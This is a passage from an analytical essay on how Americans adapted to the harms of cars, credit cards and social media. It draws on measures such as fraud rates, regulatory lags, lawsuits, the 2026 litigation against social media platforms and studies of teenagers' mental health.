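Blood samples made the harm measurable. Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that the average lead in Americans' blood had fallen by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in the use of leaded petrol. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in early childhood, with a combined loss of 824 million IQ points. That total comes from a model and is uncertain. The traffic death rate per mile did not reflect this harm. It fell by 54% between 1950 and 1980, when lead exposure was at its worst, and would have fallen just as far if lead had stayed in petrol.

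The rate also depends on who no longer uses the road. The historian Peter Norton describes in *Street Rivals* (2007) and a later book how city streets changed in the 1920s. By custom, pedestrians had as much right to the street as anyone, children played in it, and newspapers and judges tended to blame the driver when someone was killed. In 1923 more than 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to fit every car with a device limiting it to 25 miles per hour. Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned against the measure, and voters rejected it. The industry then promoted a different idea of safety, in which streets were for cars and pedestrians crossed at corners. Motor clubs popularised "jaywalker", an insult for a country bumpkin who did not know how to walk in a city. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted strict rules for pedestrians, which other cities copied.

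These rules may well have saved lives, but they did so partly by making people give up their use of the street. The death rate per mile driven can fall because streets become safer or because people no longer dare to walk on them. Among American children aged 5 to 14, 48% walked or cycled to school in 1969, compared with 13% in 2009. IIHS reports that the crash death rate for children under 13 fell by 80% between 1975 and 2024. Child seats and better cars account for some of that decline, and having fewer children on the streets accounts for some of the rest. By Bernardi and colleagues' definition, only the child seats and better cars are adaptation to cars, since keeping children off the streets meant giving up a different activity to make room for cars.

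### A reading on all five measures

The number of registered cars rose from 8,000 to 26.7 million in thirty years, though registrations overstate household ownership and are a poor guide to the ceiling on adoption. When the first law passed, under 0.1% of households had a car if Connecticut's speed limit counts as the first law, and about 80% did if the first federal vehicle standards do. That gap is too wide for any single figure to be useful. Lawsuits moved from novel questions to routine settlement over roughly half a century, but poor records and a recent rise in filings make their number a weak guide to adaptation. The death rate has fallen more than 90% since 1923, which is the strongest evidence of adaptation. It is also the most disputed, because vehicle technology explains only part of the fall, several other countries did better after 1979, and pedestrian safety has worsened since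 2009. Observed seat belt use and breath tests show that habits changed a great deal, mostly from the 1980s on, long after the equipment was available. Americans did adapt to crashes, but slowly and unevenly. They took far longer to deal with lead from gasoline, which none of the five measures would have revealed without a blood test.

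## Credit cards

In September 1958 Bank of America mailed credit cards to about 60,000 people in Fresno, California, who had not asked for them. Shops and oil companies already issued cards for use in their own outlets, and since 1950 Diners Club had offered a charge card that customers had to pay off every month. The new BankAmericard, later renamed Visa, worked in many shops and let people carry a debt from one month to the next. According to Banker & Tradesman's *This Month in History the First Credit Card*, more than 300 merchants had agreed to accept it before the mailing.

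According to *History of the Credit Card* (2019), published by the venture capital firm a16z, the bank had issued 2 million cards in California within thirteen months. Joe Williams, who designed the scheme, had assumed that late payments would never exceed 4%. More than 20% of accounts fell behind, criminals learned to copy the cards, and Williams left in less than two years. The Fresno launch had led to two separate harms: thieves spent other people's money, and customers ran up debts they could not or would not pay.

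Other banks copied the method anyway, mailing tens of millions of unrequested cards between 1966 and 1970 (Vanatta, 2024, *Plastic Capitalism*). Bankers feared they might lose customers for good if they waited for applications, because they thought that only a limited number of households deserved credit and that each would keep the first card to arrive. In Chicago, just before Christmas 1966, thieves took thousands of cards from the post office and from letterboxes, and needed only to forge a signature to use them. The National's *At least the criminal credit card fiasco of 1966 had an upside* puts the losses at $6 million to $12 million and reports that prosecutors indicted thirty business owners, some of whom had billed the banks on stolen cards and split the money with the thieves.

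### Four laws in fifty years

In 1968 Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act, which made lenders state the cost of all kinds of consumer credit in a standard form, including an annual percentage rate. The first federal law written specifically for credit cards came in October 1970. It banned unrequested cards and limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation Z amended to ban unsolicited issuance of credit cards* (1971) added the ban to the central bank's rules that January.

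Billing errors took longer to address. An article from the period that PBS has put online describes a New York congressman, Jonathan Bingham, who returned an unrequested card and then received a bill for $10.79 that his wife had already paid by cheque. He complained, and the bank's computer sent another statement with 16 cents of interest added. The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 gave customers a procedure for disputing such bills and set deadlines for the lender to reply and to correct or explain the bill. The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 restricted fees and sudden increases in interest rates.

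The next table counts the lag from the Fresno mailing to the date each law took effect.

| Law | In force | Years after Fresno | Families with a bank card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in Lending Act | 1969 | 11 | probably under 16% |
| Ban on unrequested cards, $50 cap | 1970–71 | 12 | 16% |
| Fair Credit Billing Act | 1975 | 17 | between 16% and 43% |
| CARD Act, main provisions | 2010 | 51 | about 70% |

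The surveys behind the last column took place in 1970, 1983 and 2007, and a straight line between the first two gives a little over a quarter of families in 1975. The 2007 figure covers households that used any credit card, which differs from the earlier definition, and the choice of definition matters most for the early laws. News On 6 (2000), reporting Federal Reserve figures, gives 16% of families with a bank card in 1970 but 51% with a card of any kind, including those from shops and petrol companies. Adoption at the time of the first law was therefore about one family in six or one in two, depending on which cards are counted. Counting from Diners Club would also add eight years to every lag. By any of these measures, cards were much more widespread when Congress first acted than cars were when Connecticut set its speed limit, but much less widespread than cars were when Congress regulated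 their design.

The Supreme Court loosened regulation in 1978, when its *Marquette* decision let national banks charge customers anywhere in the country the interest rate allowed in the bank's home state. Banks moved their card business to states without limits, and *Credit Cards and Retail Firms* (Hall, 2024) describes the result as the effective end of maximum interest rates nationwide. The Week's *A brief history of credit cards* credits the ruling with the rise in card ownership from 16% in 1970 to 43% in 1983. But eight of those thirteen years came before the ruling, so the two figures can't show how much of the growth it caused.

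### Who pays for a stolen card

Before 1970, many card agreements made customers pay for everything a thief bought until the customer reported the loss, and courts disagreed about when to enforce such terms. The $50 cap on customers' liability moved nearly all of that cost to the card issuer. The issuer could collect the $50 only if it had told the customer about the rule and provided a way, such as a signature, to identify the rightful user.

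Suppose, for illustration, that thieves steal one card in 1,000 each year and spend $500 on each. If customers bear the loss, the issuer has little reason to pay for checks, except to keep its customers happy. If the law caps the customer's loss at $50, the issuer loses $450 per stolen card, or 45 cents a year for every card in circulation. A system that halves the thieves' spending then saves the issuer 25 cents per card a year, so it is worth buying at 15 cents. The issuer is also best able to stop the fraud, because it sees every transaction and can refuse one in seconds, while the customer may find out only when the bill arrives. Congress never adjusted the cap for inflation. The original $50 would be worth around $400 today, so issuers now bear a larger share of each theft than they did at first.

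The liability cap probably makes customers somewhat less careful with their cards, since they bear almost none of the cost, but a careless customer can do less damage than a bank that doesn't check for fraud. Nobody can measure the cap's effect cleanly, because it began nationwide at once and left no comparison group.

The ban on unrequested cards dealt with the problem that prompted it, the theft of new cards on their way to customers. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), a Federal Reserve study, sorts card fraud in 2016 into six types. Four types that do not include these thefts account for $7.25 billion of the $7.48 billion total, so the thefts made up at most about 3%. Issuers also helped by sending out cards that do not work until the customer activates them.

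Debit cards offer some later evidence on who bears the cost of fraud. They take money straight from a bank account and fall under a separate law, which protects customers less if they are slow to report a loss. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* gives total debit fraud at larger banks and each party's share. Multiplying the two gives the following losses, in cents per $100 spent.

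| Who bears the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Card issuers | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Merchants | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Cardholders | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Total | 7.8 | 17.6 |

Total fraud per dollar more than doubled, but card issuers, the banks that approve the payments, lost hardly any more than before. Merchants and customers bore almost all of the increase. This may be because issuers worked hardest on the fraud they had to pay for, because more shopping moved online, where the card networks' rules usually leave the merchant with the loss, or both.

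### Fraud per $100 spent

Fraud per dollar is the card equivalent of deaths per mile. The Federal Reserve's regular payments study first published aggregate fraud estimates in 2013, more than half a century after Fresno, so there is no long official series like the one for road deaths. Gerdes and colleagues used two shorter series. In a survey of banks, which included cash withdrawals, card fraud was 8.0 cents per $100 in 2012 and 10.8 cents in 2015. In a survey of card networks, which left out cash withdrawals, it was 13.6 cents in 2015 and 13.5 cents in 2016. Comparing the 2012 figure with the 2016 one would show a rise of more than two-thirds, but part of that rise comes from the change of survey.

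The broadest source for recent years is a trade publication, the Nilson Report. Its *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) estimates that worldwide fraud losses fell from 6.58 cents per $100 of card volume in 2023 to 6.43 cents in 2024. The United States had 26.31% of the volume and 41.87% of the losses, which works out to about 10.2 cents per $100, compared with 5.1 cents for the rest of the world.

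The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect their own figures from payment companies. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* gives a 2024 fraud rate of 3.3 cents per €100 for cards issued in the European Economic Area. The half-yearly rate rose from 2.6 cents in early 2022 to 3.4 cents in early 2024, then fell to 3.1 cents.

American card spending therefore seems to attract about three times as much fraud as European spending, but the ratio is rough. Nilson counts cash withdrawals as card volume and includes only losses to card companies, merchants and payment processors. The European figure excludes cash withdrawals and includes the full value of fraudulent payments, whoever bears the loss. Nilson's 10.2 cents for all American cards is also probably too low, because the Federal Reserve reported 17.6 cents for debit cards a year earlier, and in 2016 debit cards had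 only about half the fraud rate of credit cards.

All these rates miss a growing kind of loss, payments that criminals trick people into making. Gerdes and colleagues count a payment as fraud only if the cardholder did not authorise it. Visa (2026) calls scams a primary threat and identified nearly $1 billion in attempted scam fraud in the second half of 2025, while fraud on the digital card numbers stored on phones and other devices fell by 9.6% in a year. A fraud rate can fall because criminals have switched from stealing card details to tricking people into paying.

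### Chip cards and the move online

The American change to chip cards in 2015 shows how harm can move instead of disappearing. The magnetic stripe on an older card holds fixed data, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copied code can't be reused. In October 2015 the card networks began assigning losses from counterfeit cards used in shops to whichever side, the merchant or the issuer, had not adopted the chip. Chip payments rose from 3.2% of in-person card spending in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016.

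Gerdes and colleagues report that counterfeit fraud fell that year from $3.05 billion to $2.62 billion, and in-person fraud of all kinds fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion. Remote fraud, most of it online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, and the overall fraud rate hardly changed.

Some of the rise in remote fraud came from more remote shopping. The published totals and rates imply that remote spending grew by about 11%, which would have added about $0.4 billion of fraud at the 2015 rate. The remaining $0.8 billion came from a higher rate of fraud per remote dollar. In-person fraud was about $0.9 billion lower than it would have been at the 2015 rate. So the higher remote fraud rate offset roughly nine-tenths of what shops and banks saved on in-person fraud.

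That fraction is an upper estimate of displacement. The bank survey had already recorded a rising rate of remote fraud between 2012 and 2015, before most Americans had chip cards, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. Gerdes and colleagues warn against concluding much from two years of data. A better test would compare the United States with a similar country that did not change its cards in the same year.

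The gain in shops did not last for all cards either. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, tracked debit card fraud up to 2023. Between 2015 and 2021 the counterfeit rate fell on the smaller networks, which traditionally require a personal identification number (PIN), but not on the larger ones, such as Visa and Mastercard. Fraud with lost and stolen cards rose on both, since a chip doesn't stop a thief who has the real card. In 2023 in-person fraud on the larger networks was 14.2 cents per $100, compared with 1.0 cent in Australia and 0.7 in Europe, for debit and credit cards together.

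The most likely reason is that Australian and European customers normally enter a PIN with the chip, while most American credit card customers do not. In the 2015 bank survey, American in-person payments and withdrawals had a fraud rate of 4.0 cents with a PIN and 12.8 cents without one. This comparison slightly overstates the PIN's effect because the transactions with a PIN were almost all debit card payments and cash withdrawals.

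Remote fraud in 2023 was 19.2 cents per $100 in Australia and 10.3 cents in Europe, both also below the American debit rates. For many electronic payments, European law requires strong customer authentication, which means two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. The EBA and ECB find that card payments with this check generally have lower fraud rates. Fraud was also about seventeen times as common on payments to recipients outside the area, where the rule may not apply, as on domestic ones. Payments abroad are riskier for other reasons as well, so the law can explain only part of that difference. Most of the remaining fraud in both Australia and Europe is online, where criminals would be expected to move once fraud in shops became harder.

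### Debt and the CARD Act

Debt differs from fraud because the customer chose the card and the issuer profits from the harm. Borrowing is also the card's main benefit, so the amount owed is a poor measure of harm. Americans owe more than $1 trillion on cards, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *House of Cards*, and many are glad to have the credit. A better measure is how much borrowers pay for a given amount of debt, especially in charges they did not expect.

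*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) used monthly records of 160 million accounts to measure where the eight largest card banks made their profit in the two years before the CARD Act took full effect. Customers with credit scores below 620, the riskiest group, paid 20.6% of their balance a year in interest and another 23.3% in fees. The banks wrote off 30.8% of those balances as uncollectable and still made a profit of 7.9%, more than on any other group. They lost money on customers with middling scores. A bank that profits this way has a much weaker incentive to help its customers avoid late fees than to stop thieves.

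From February 2010 the act barred banks from charging customers for exceeding their credit limit unless they had agreed to this in advance. From August it limited most late fees to $25. Because the law arrived during a financial crisis, simply comparing fees before and after could not isolate its effect. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used small-business credit cards as a control group. Banks issue these cards through the same departments and check the owner's personal credit score, but the act did not cover them. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in fees on business cards from the change on consumer cards. If fees had fallen by 6 points on consumer cards and 1 point on business cards, the estimated effect of the law would be a fall of 5 points. The estimate is right only if fees on the two kinds of card would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had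 before the act.

Fees for customers with credit scores below 660 fell by 5.3% of their average balance, or about $58 per account a year, mostly because over-limit fees nearly disappeared. For everyone else, fees fell by 0.5%, or about $8. Scaled up to all American card debt, the saving was $11.9 billion a year. For comparison, total card fraud in the United States was about $14 billion in 2024, according to Nilson's figures.

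The banking industry predicted that issuers would recover the money by raising interest rates or lending less. The best estimate was that they recovered none of it, though the data were consistent with their recovering as much as 61%. Even in that case, the saving would have been about $4.6 billion a year. Credit limits and balances did not change. Agarwal and colleagues could not say much about new accounts, because those estimates were too imprecise, or about effects after the first two years.

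The act also required disclosure, the approach Congress had mainly relied on since 1968. Statements had to show how long it would take to clear the debt with minimum payments, and what monthly payment would clear it in 36 months. The share of accounts paying at the 36-month rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. This saved cardholders at most $57 million a year in interest, about a two-hundredth of what the fee limits saved them.

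Fraud and debt therefore followed almost opposite patterns. Congress protected customers from fraud twelve years after Fresno and gave issuers a reason to fight it, yet the US fraud rate is high by international standards and, for debit cards, more than doubled after 2011. Congress waited half a century to act on fees, while lenders had every reason to leave things as they were, but the harm then fell within months. Because balances stayed the same, the fall in fees meets Bernardi and colleagues' definition of adaptation, which is less harm for the same amount of use. One difference is that fees had a single source, which a rule could close off. Criminals look for other ways to commit fraud when one is blocked, whereas banks evidently don't always manage to replace a lost fee.

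### Debt-collection suits

Unpaid card debts also lead to many lawsuits in American state courts. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020) estimates that debt suits of all kinds, including those over medical bills and car loans, rose from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and from one in nine civil cases to one in four. In the places studied, more than 70% ended in default judgments, in which the collector wins because the defendant never answers. Fewer than one defendant in ten had a lawyer.

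These suits are numerous even though almost nobody disputes the law, which says that people must repay what they borrowed. The number of suits is therefore a poor measure of legal uncertainty here. Collectors file so many because they are cheap to win. Suppose a collector sues over debts of $3,000 each, wins 90% of the time and collects a quarter of each judgment, for an average of $675 per suit. Filing costs $200, and a case costs another $1,000 if the defendant fights back. If one defendant in ten fights, the average cost is $300 and the collector makes money. If six in ten fight, it is $800 and the collector stops filing. The number of suits therefore depends a great deal on how few defendants fight back, as well as on how many debts go unpaid.

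The number of collection suits reflects both settled law and continuing harm and cannot separate them. A default judgment may be correct, or it may be for the wrong sum or against the wrong person, and nobody checks unless the defendant appears. It can lead to deductions from wages. Banks recover little, about 4% of what they write off in the data that Agarwal and colleagues used, and they often sell old debts cheaply to companies that sue. More informative measures would be suits per defaulted account, or the share of judgments in which the collector had produced proof of the debt. Some states have tightened their rules on such proof, and comparing them with states that have not would come closer to showing whether courts correct errors or let them through.

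### Cards on the five measures

The share of families with a bank card rose along an S-shaped curve from 16% in 1970 to 68% in 1998, but this doesn't measure how much each family borrowed or spent. The legal lag was 12 years for the first card law and 51 years for the first strict limits on fees, so it depends on which harm the law addressed. Lawsuits are a poor guide because the most common kind involves little legal dispute. Harm rates are the most useful of the five measures, and they show mixed progress. Card fraud costs about 10 cents per $100 in the United States and 3 cents in Europe, with no lasting improvement in the American rate, while the CARD Act cut borrowers' fees by an amount close to the whole national loss from fraud. Payment habits were hard to change. In bank data from 2008 to 2011, customers paid the full balance on about 30% of the accounts that owed anything and the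 minimum or less on 26%, and a clearer statement barely changed what they paid. Americans adapted to card fraud mainly by shifting the losses to someone else, and to expensive cards only after Congress limited the price.

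## Social media

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006. Social media reached half of American adults seven years after the Harvard opening, while bank cards took more than twenty-five years. The harms that worry people most are depression, anxiety and eating disorders in teenagers. These are much harder to count than crashes or stolen money, and researchers still disagree about how much of them social media causes.

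### Adults and teenagers online

Pew Research Center (2015), a polling organisation, reports that 7% of American adults used at least one social networking site in 2005, 25% in 2008, 50% in 2011 and 65% in 2015. Its *Demographics of Social Media Users and Adoption in the United States* (2021) gives 5% for 2005 and 72% for 2021. The 2005 figures differ because Pew asked the question twice that year. The share was 5% in March and 8% in December, and 7% seems to be the rounded average.

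These figures fit an S-shaped curve well. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 72%, drawn through the 2008 and 2011 figures, gives 8% for 2005 and 68% for 2015, close to what Pew found. The ceiling comes from the 2021 survey alone.

Pew's next large survey, *Americans' Social Media Use 2025*, covered 5,022 adults between February and June 2025. The Dallas Express reports that 84% used YouTube, 71% Facebook, 50% Instagram and 37% TikTok. Whether adoption has passed 72% depends on whether YouTube counts as social media, which YouTube's lawyers have denied in court. TikTok's share rose from 21% in 2021, but part of the increase may be because Pew stopped relying on telephone interviews in 2023.

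Teenagers adopted social media much earlier than adults. In a Pew survey in late 2006, 55% of 12- to 17-year-olds who were online used a social networking site, when only 11% of adults did. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) found that about nine in ten 13- to 17-year-olds used YouTube, at least six in ten used TikTok and Instagram, 55% used Snapchat, and 31% used Facebook, down from 71% ten years earlier.

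Heavy use became more common too. The share of teenagers who told Pew they were online "almost constantly" rose from 24% in 2014–15 to 46% in 2022. The product also changed. Facebook in 2005 was mainly a set of profile pages that students looked up, while TikTok plays an endless series of videos chosen by software. An adoption curve shows neither change, because it counts a 15-year-old in either period as one user.

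### Rules older than the platforms

Two American laws governed social media by default, and Congress passed both before the platforms existed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post on it. Someone defamed on Facebook can therefore sue the person who wrote the post, but usually not Facebook. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. It applies when a service is aimed at children or the company knows a user is a child.

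Most platforms responded to the privacy act by banning children under 13 and asking new users for their date of birth, but many children lied. In 2011, danah boyd and colleagues surveyed American parents for *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age*. Of the parents with a 12-year-old, 55% said the child had a Facebook account, and most of these parents had helped to open it.

Rules written for platforms came much later. The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, since August 2023. They must assess and reduce the risks that their design creates, including risks to minors. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the duties to protect children became enforceable in July 2025.

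In the United States, the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024, but the bill expired without a vote in the House. Several states passed their own laws. Utah passed one in March 2023 requiring parental consent for minors' accounts. The state replaced it after the industry sued, and a federal judge blocked the replacement. Another judge blocked a similar Arkansas law the day before it was to take effect. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age checks while a lawsuit continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

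The regulatory lag could end at any of these dates, or at others.

| Possible end of the lag | Date | Years after Facebook's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Xanga, a blogging network, pays $1 million under the children's privacy act | 2006 | 2 |
| The Digital Services Act binds the largest platforms | 2023 | 19 |
| Britain can enforce duties to protect children | 2025 | 21 |
| Mississippi can enforce its age checks | 2025 | 21 |
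| The EU issues its first fine under the Digital Services Act | 2025 | 21 |
| Meta accepts time limits for minors in a court settlement | 2026 | 22 |

The penalty on Xanga shows that older general law can be applied to a new technology quickly. It also shows why the first enforcement of any rule is a poor end date for measuring adaptation, because the case concerned children's data, not how long they stayed online. The EU's first fine, €120 million against X, has the same problem because it was for misleading blue check marks and poor access to data on advertising.

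A better end date for the lag is the first enforcement of a rule aimed at the harm in question. By this measure, the lag for children's privacy was two years, and 11% of adults and about half of teenagers used social media at the time of the first law. For compulsive use by minors, the lag was more than twenty years, by which time nearly every teenager was a user. Australia's minimum age of 16, which took effect in December 2025, had a similar lag.

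### What makes a mass tort mature

Much of the American pressure on platforms has come from lawsuits rather than statutes. A mass tort is a case in which many people claim that the same product injured them. In *Resolving Mature Mass Tort Litigation* (1989), Francis McGovern, an American law professor who helped judges manage asbestos claims, called a mass tort mature once the parties had exchanged essentially all the evidence, juries had returned several verdicts, and the plaintiffs' case had stayed strong throughout. By then, appeal courts have usually decided the new legal questions and little new evidence is likely to appear. Both sides can then value a new claim by looking at old ones, as insurers learned to do with car crashes.

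Courts can make serious mistakes if they act earlier. In the 1980s, many people with haemophilia caught HIV from blood products. The manufacturers won 12 of the first 13 trials, but a federal judge still planned to have a single jury decide whether they had been negligent towards thousands of plaintiffs. An appeals court blocked the plan in 1995, partly because one verdict could have bankrupted companies that had won nearly every trial so far.

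Companies can also agree to a large settlement before scientists have established whether their product caused the harm. In 1994 makers of silicone breast implants agreed to pay $4.25 billion to women who blamed the implants for diseases such as lupus. The deal fell apart the next year because too many women filed claims. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, found no good evidence that implants caused such diseases, though it confirmed that they often ruptured and led to further surgery. The companies had agreed to the sum more because they feared juries than because the evidence was strong.

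### The trials of 2026

Schools, individuals and state attorneys general have filed more than 10,000 suits against Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), YouTube, Snap and TikTok in five years, according to Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper citing Bloomberg. The suits fall into three main groups. A federal judge in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, oversees thousands of cases together until they are ready for trial, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. A state judge in Los Angeles, Carolyn Kuhl, manages a similar group of California cases. New Mexico and some other states sued in their own courts.

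Section 230 shields the companies from liability for what users post, so plaintiffs in all of these cases blame the design of the product, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications. An earlier case, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), had shown that this could work. After three young men died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles per hour, a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The court held that the claim concerned Snap's own product and not anyone's post.

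In the first Los Angeles trial, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM said that she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that Judge Kuhl refused a new trial in June and that both companies appealed in July.

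New Mexico won its trial against Meta the same month. The jury found thousands of violations of consumer law and set a penalty of $375 million. In August the judge added $567 million to address harm to young people and ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month (ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026)). Meta disputes the verdict. In October a court ordered it to pay New Mexico another $25 billion, but that case arose from the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data and did not involve minors.

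The largest case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August and settled eight days later. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the settlement the same day. Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Forty-seven states joined, but Florida refused because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

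The terms of Meta's settlement resemble a regulation more than a payment for past harm. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6am, both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide the number of likes from minors, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and accept an independent auditor. If rival platforms agree to similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10pm to 7am. This condition reflects the risk of displacement, since a teenager who has used up two hours on Instagram can open TikTok. CyberInsider reports that most terms last ten years, but the time limit and night block initially last only five.

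The remaining cases have mostly settled. Breathitt County, a small Kentucky school district whose case was due to be the first school trial in Oakland, settled in May. *Taken for a Googley Ride* (Boninger, 2026) gives the sums as $9 million from Meta, $8 million each from Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance, and $2.01 million from Google, which owns YouTube. In the second Los Angeles trial, Meta settled during jury selection at the end of October and Snap settled a few days later. In November YouTube agreed in principle to pay school districts about $3 billion, but the deal will become final only if a majority of them sign. The next federal test case, brought by the school district in Tucson, is due to go to trial in February 2027.

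This litigation was not yet mature by McGovern's test at the start of December 2026. The companies have handed over a lot of internal research, and plaintiffs have won both main jury trials, but two verdicts on different legal theories are a small sample. No appeal court has ruled on either verdict, and a decision that Section 230 protects features such as autoplay would reduce the value of thousands of claims.

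Penalty amounts have not stabilized either. Before the Oakland trial, the states asked for $1.4 trillion, while Meta estimated the proper penalty at $4 million. The judge called both figures extreme, according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*. Under the simple model of settlement, a gap that wide should lead to a trial. The two sides probably settled because each feared an intolerable outcome, and the model leaves out that fear.

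Payments to the states vary just as widely. New Mexico's two awards for harm to minors total $942 million, or about $440 per resident. Minnesota will receive between $214 million and $307 million from the settlement, or about $37 to $53 per resident. New Mexico, which went to trial, stands to get eight to twelve times as much per resident, but it could still lose on appeal, a risk Minnesota almost certainly doesn't face.

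School claims come closer to having a standard settlement amount. Boninger counts more than 1,600 districts with complaints, and $3 billion divided among them would be about $1.9 million each, close to what Google paid Breathitt. But Reuters' *YouTube nears $3 billion settlement with US school districts over addiction claims* (2026) refers to thousands of districts, which would lower the average. Districts also range from a few hundred pupils to hundreds of thousands, so one average may not fit them all.

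Boninger also criticises Breathitt's agreement with Google for releasing the company from future claims over students' use of many products, including Chromebooks, Google Search and the school version of its Gemini chatbot. If other districts sign similar agreements, lawsuits will become rarer whether or not the products become safer.

### Why nobody can state a harm rate

Governments can calculate a road death rate because police and doctors agree on what a road death is, and because miles driven can be estimated. Social media has no agreed count of harms and no comparable estimate of use. Depression has many causes, and a doctor who diagnoses it doesn't record whether an app contributed. In the KGM trial, twelve jurors needed five weeks to decide whether apps had contributed to one woman's depression.

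Exposure is nearly as hard to measure. Most studies ask people how long they spend online, and their answers are often inaccurate. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (2021), Parry and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between such answers and device logs. Even accurate totals would count an hour of messaging a friend the same as an hour of watching videos about self-harm. Platforms have much better records, but outsiders rarely see them. The Meta settlement sets up a research foundation that will receive data from consenting users, who may differ from other users.

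A rate of harm per user also leaves out harm to people who don't use the platform. If a girl's friends stop meeting in person because they are all on Instagram, she loses their company whether or not she has an account.

Without a rate of harm from social media, people look at how common depression is overall. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a large federal survey, asks teenagers about the symptoms of a major depressive episode, which is at least two weeks of low mood or loss of interest together with other symptoms. The share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had an episode in the past year was 8.8% in 2005 and 8.2% in 2011. It rose to 15.7% in 2019 and 20.8% in 2021, then fell to 18.1% in 2023 and 15.4% in 2024. The survey moved partly online during the pandemic, so the figures from 2021 on are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, but that change does not explain the fall after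 2021.

A second federal survey shows a smaller improvement. The share of high-school students who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 28% in 2011 to 42% in 2021, then fell to 40% in 2023.

The fall is hard to explain if social media alone caused the rise, because teenagers' use of the main platforms hardly changed between 2022 and 2025. The pandemic may have added a temporary peak to a longer rise. In that case, the 2024 figure has only returned to its 2019 level, which was already nearly twice that of 2011. Platforms may also have become less harmful per hour of use, which would be adaptation, but the survey can't show that.

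### Facebook's arrival at colleges, and paid breaks from it

The best evidence on cause comes from how Facebook spread. It opened at one group of colleges after another between 2004 and 2006, so students at some colleges had it when similar students elsewhere did not. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, matches Facebook's opening dates at 775 colleges with a national survey of student health. Like the study of the CARD Act, it uses difference-in-differences, with colleges still waiting for Facebook as the control group.

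Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations on an index, enough to move the median student to about the 53rd percentile for poor mental health. Reports of severe depression rose by about 7% from their earlier levels, and reports of anxiety disorders by about 20%. The students most likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others suffered most, which suggests that such comparisons are a mechanism.

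The design is strong because the whole college gained access to Facebook at once, so the estimate includes effects that pass from one student to another. The estimate is less informative about the present because Facebook had no news feed for most of this period, few people could use it on a phone, and the students were adults or nearly so.

Other researchers have paid people to stop using social media. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues offered American users $102 to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 elections. The users gained about an hour a day, knew less about the news, and reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher than a control group did. In 2025, Allcott and colleagues reported a much larger experiment, which ran for six weeks before the 2020 election with about 35,000 people. Emotional state improved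 by 0.06 standard deviations for those who left Facebook, 0.04 for those who left Instagram, and about 0.11 for women under 25 who left Instagram.

These effects are small and fairly consistent, and about the same size as the effect Braghieri and colleagues found in the opposite direction. In a review of 27 experiments, Christopher Ferguson (2024) also found a small average benefit but could not distinguish it from zero. Critics replied that Ferguson had pooled breaks of a day or two, when people may miss their phones, with breaks of several weeks, which tend to show more benefit.

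None of these experiments can measure the harm of being left out, because the person who quits still lives among people who haven't. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this with college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept it, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, give it up. Many seem to use TikTok mainly because others do, so their use is weak evidence that they benefit from it.

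### Haidt and the critics

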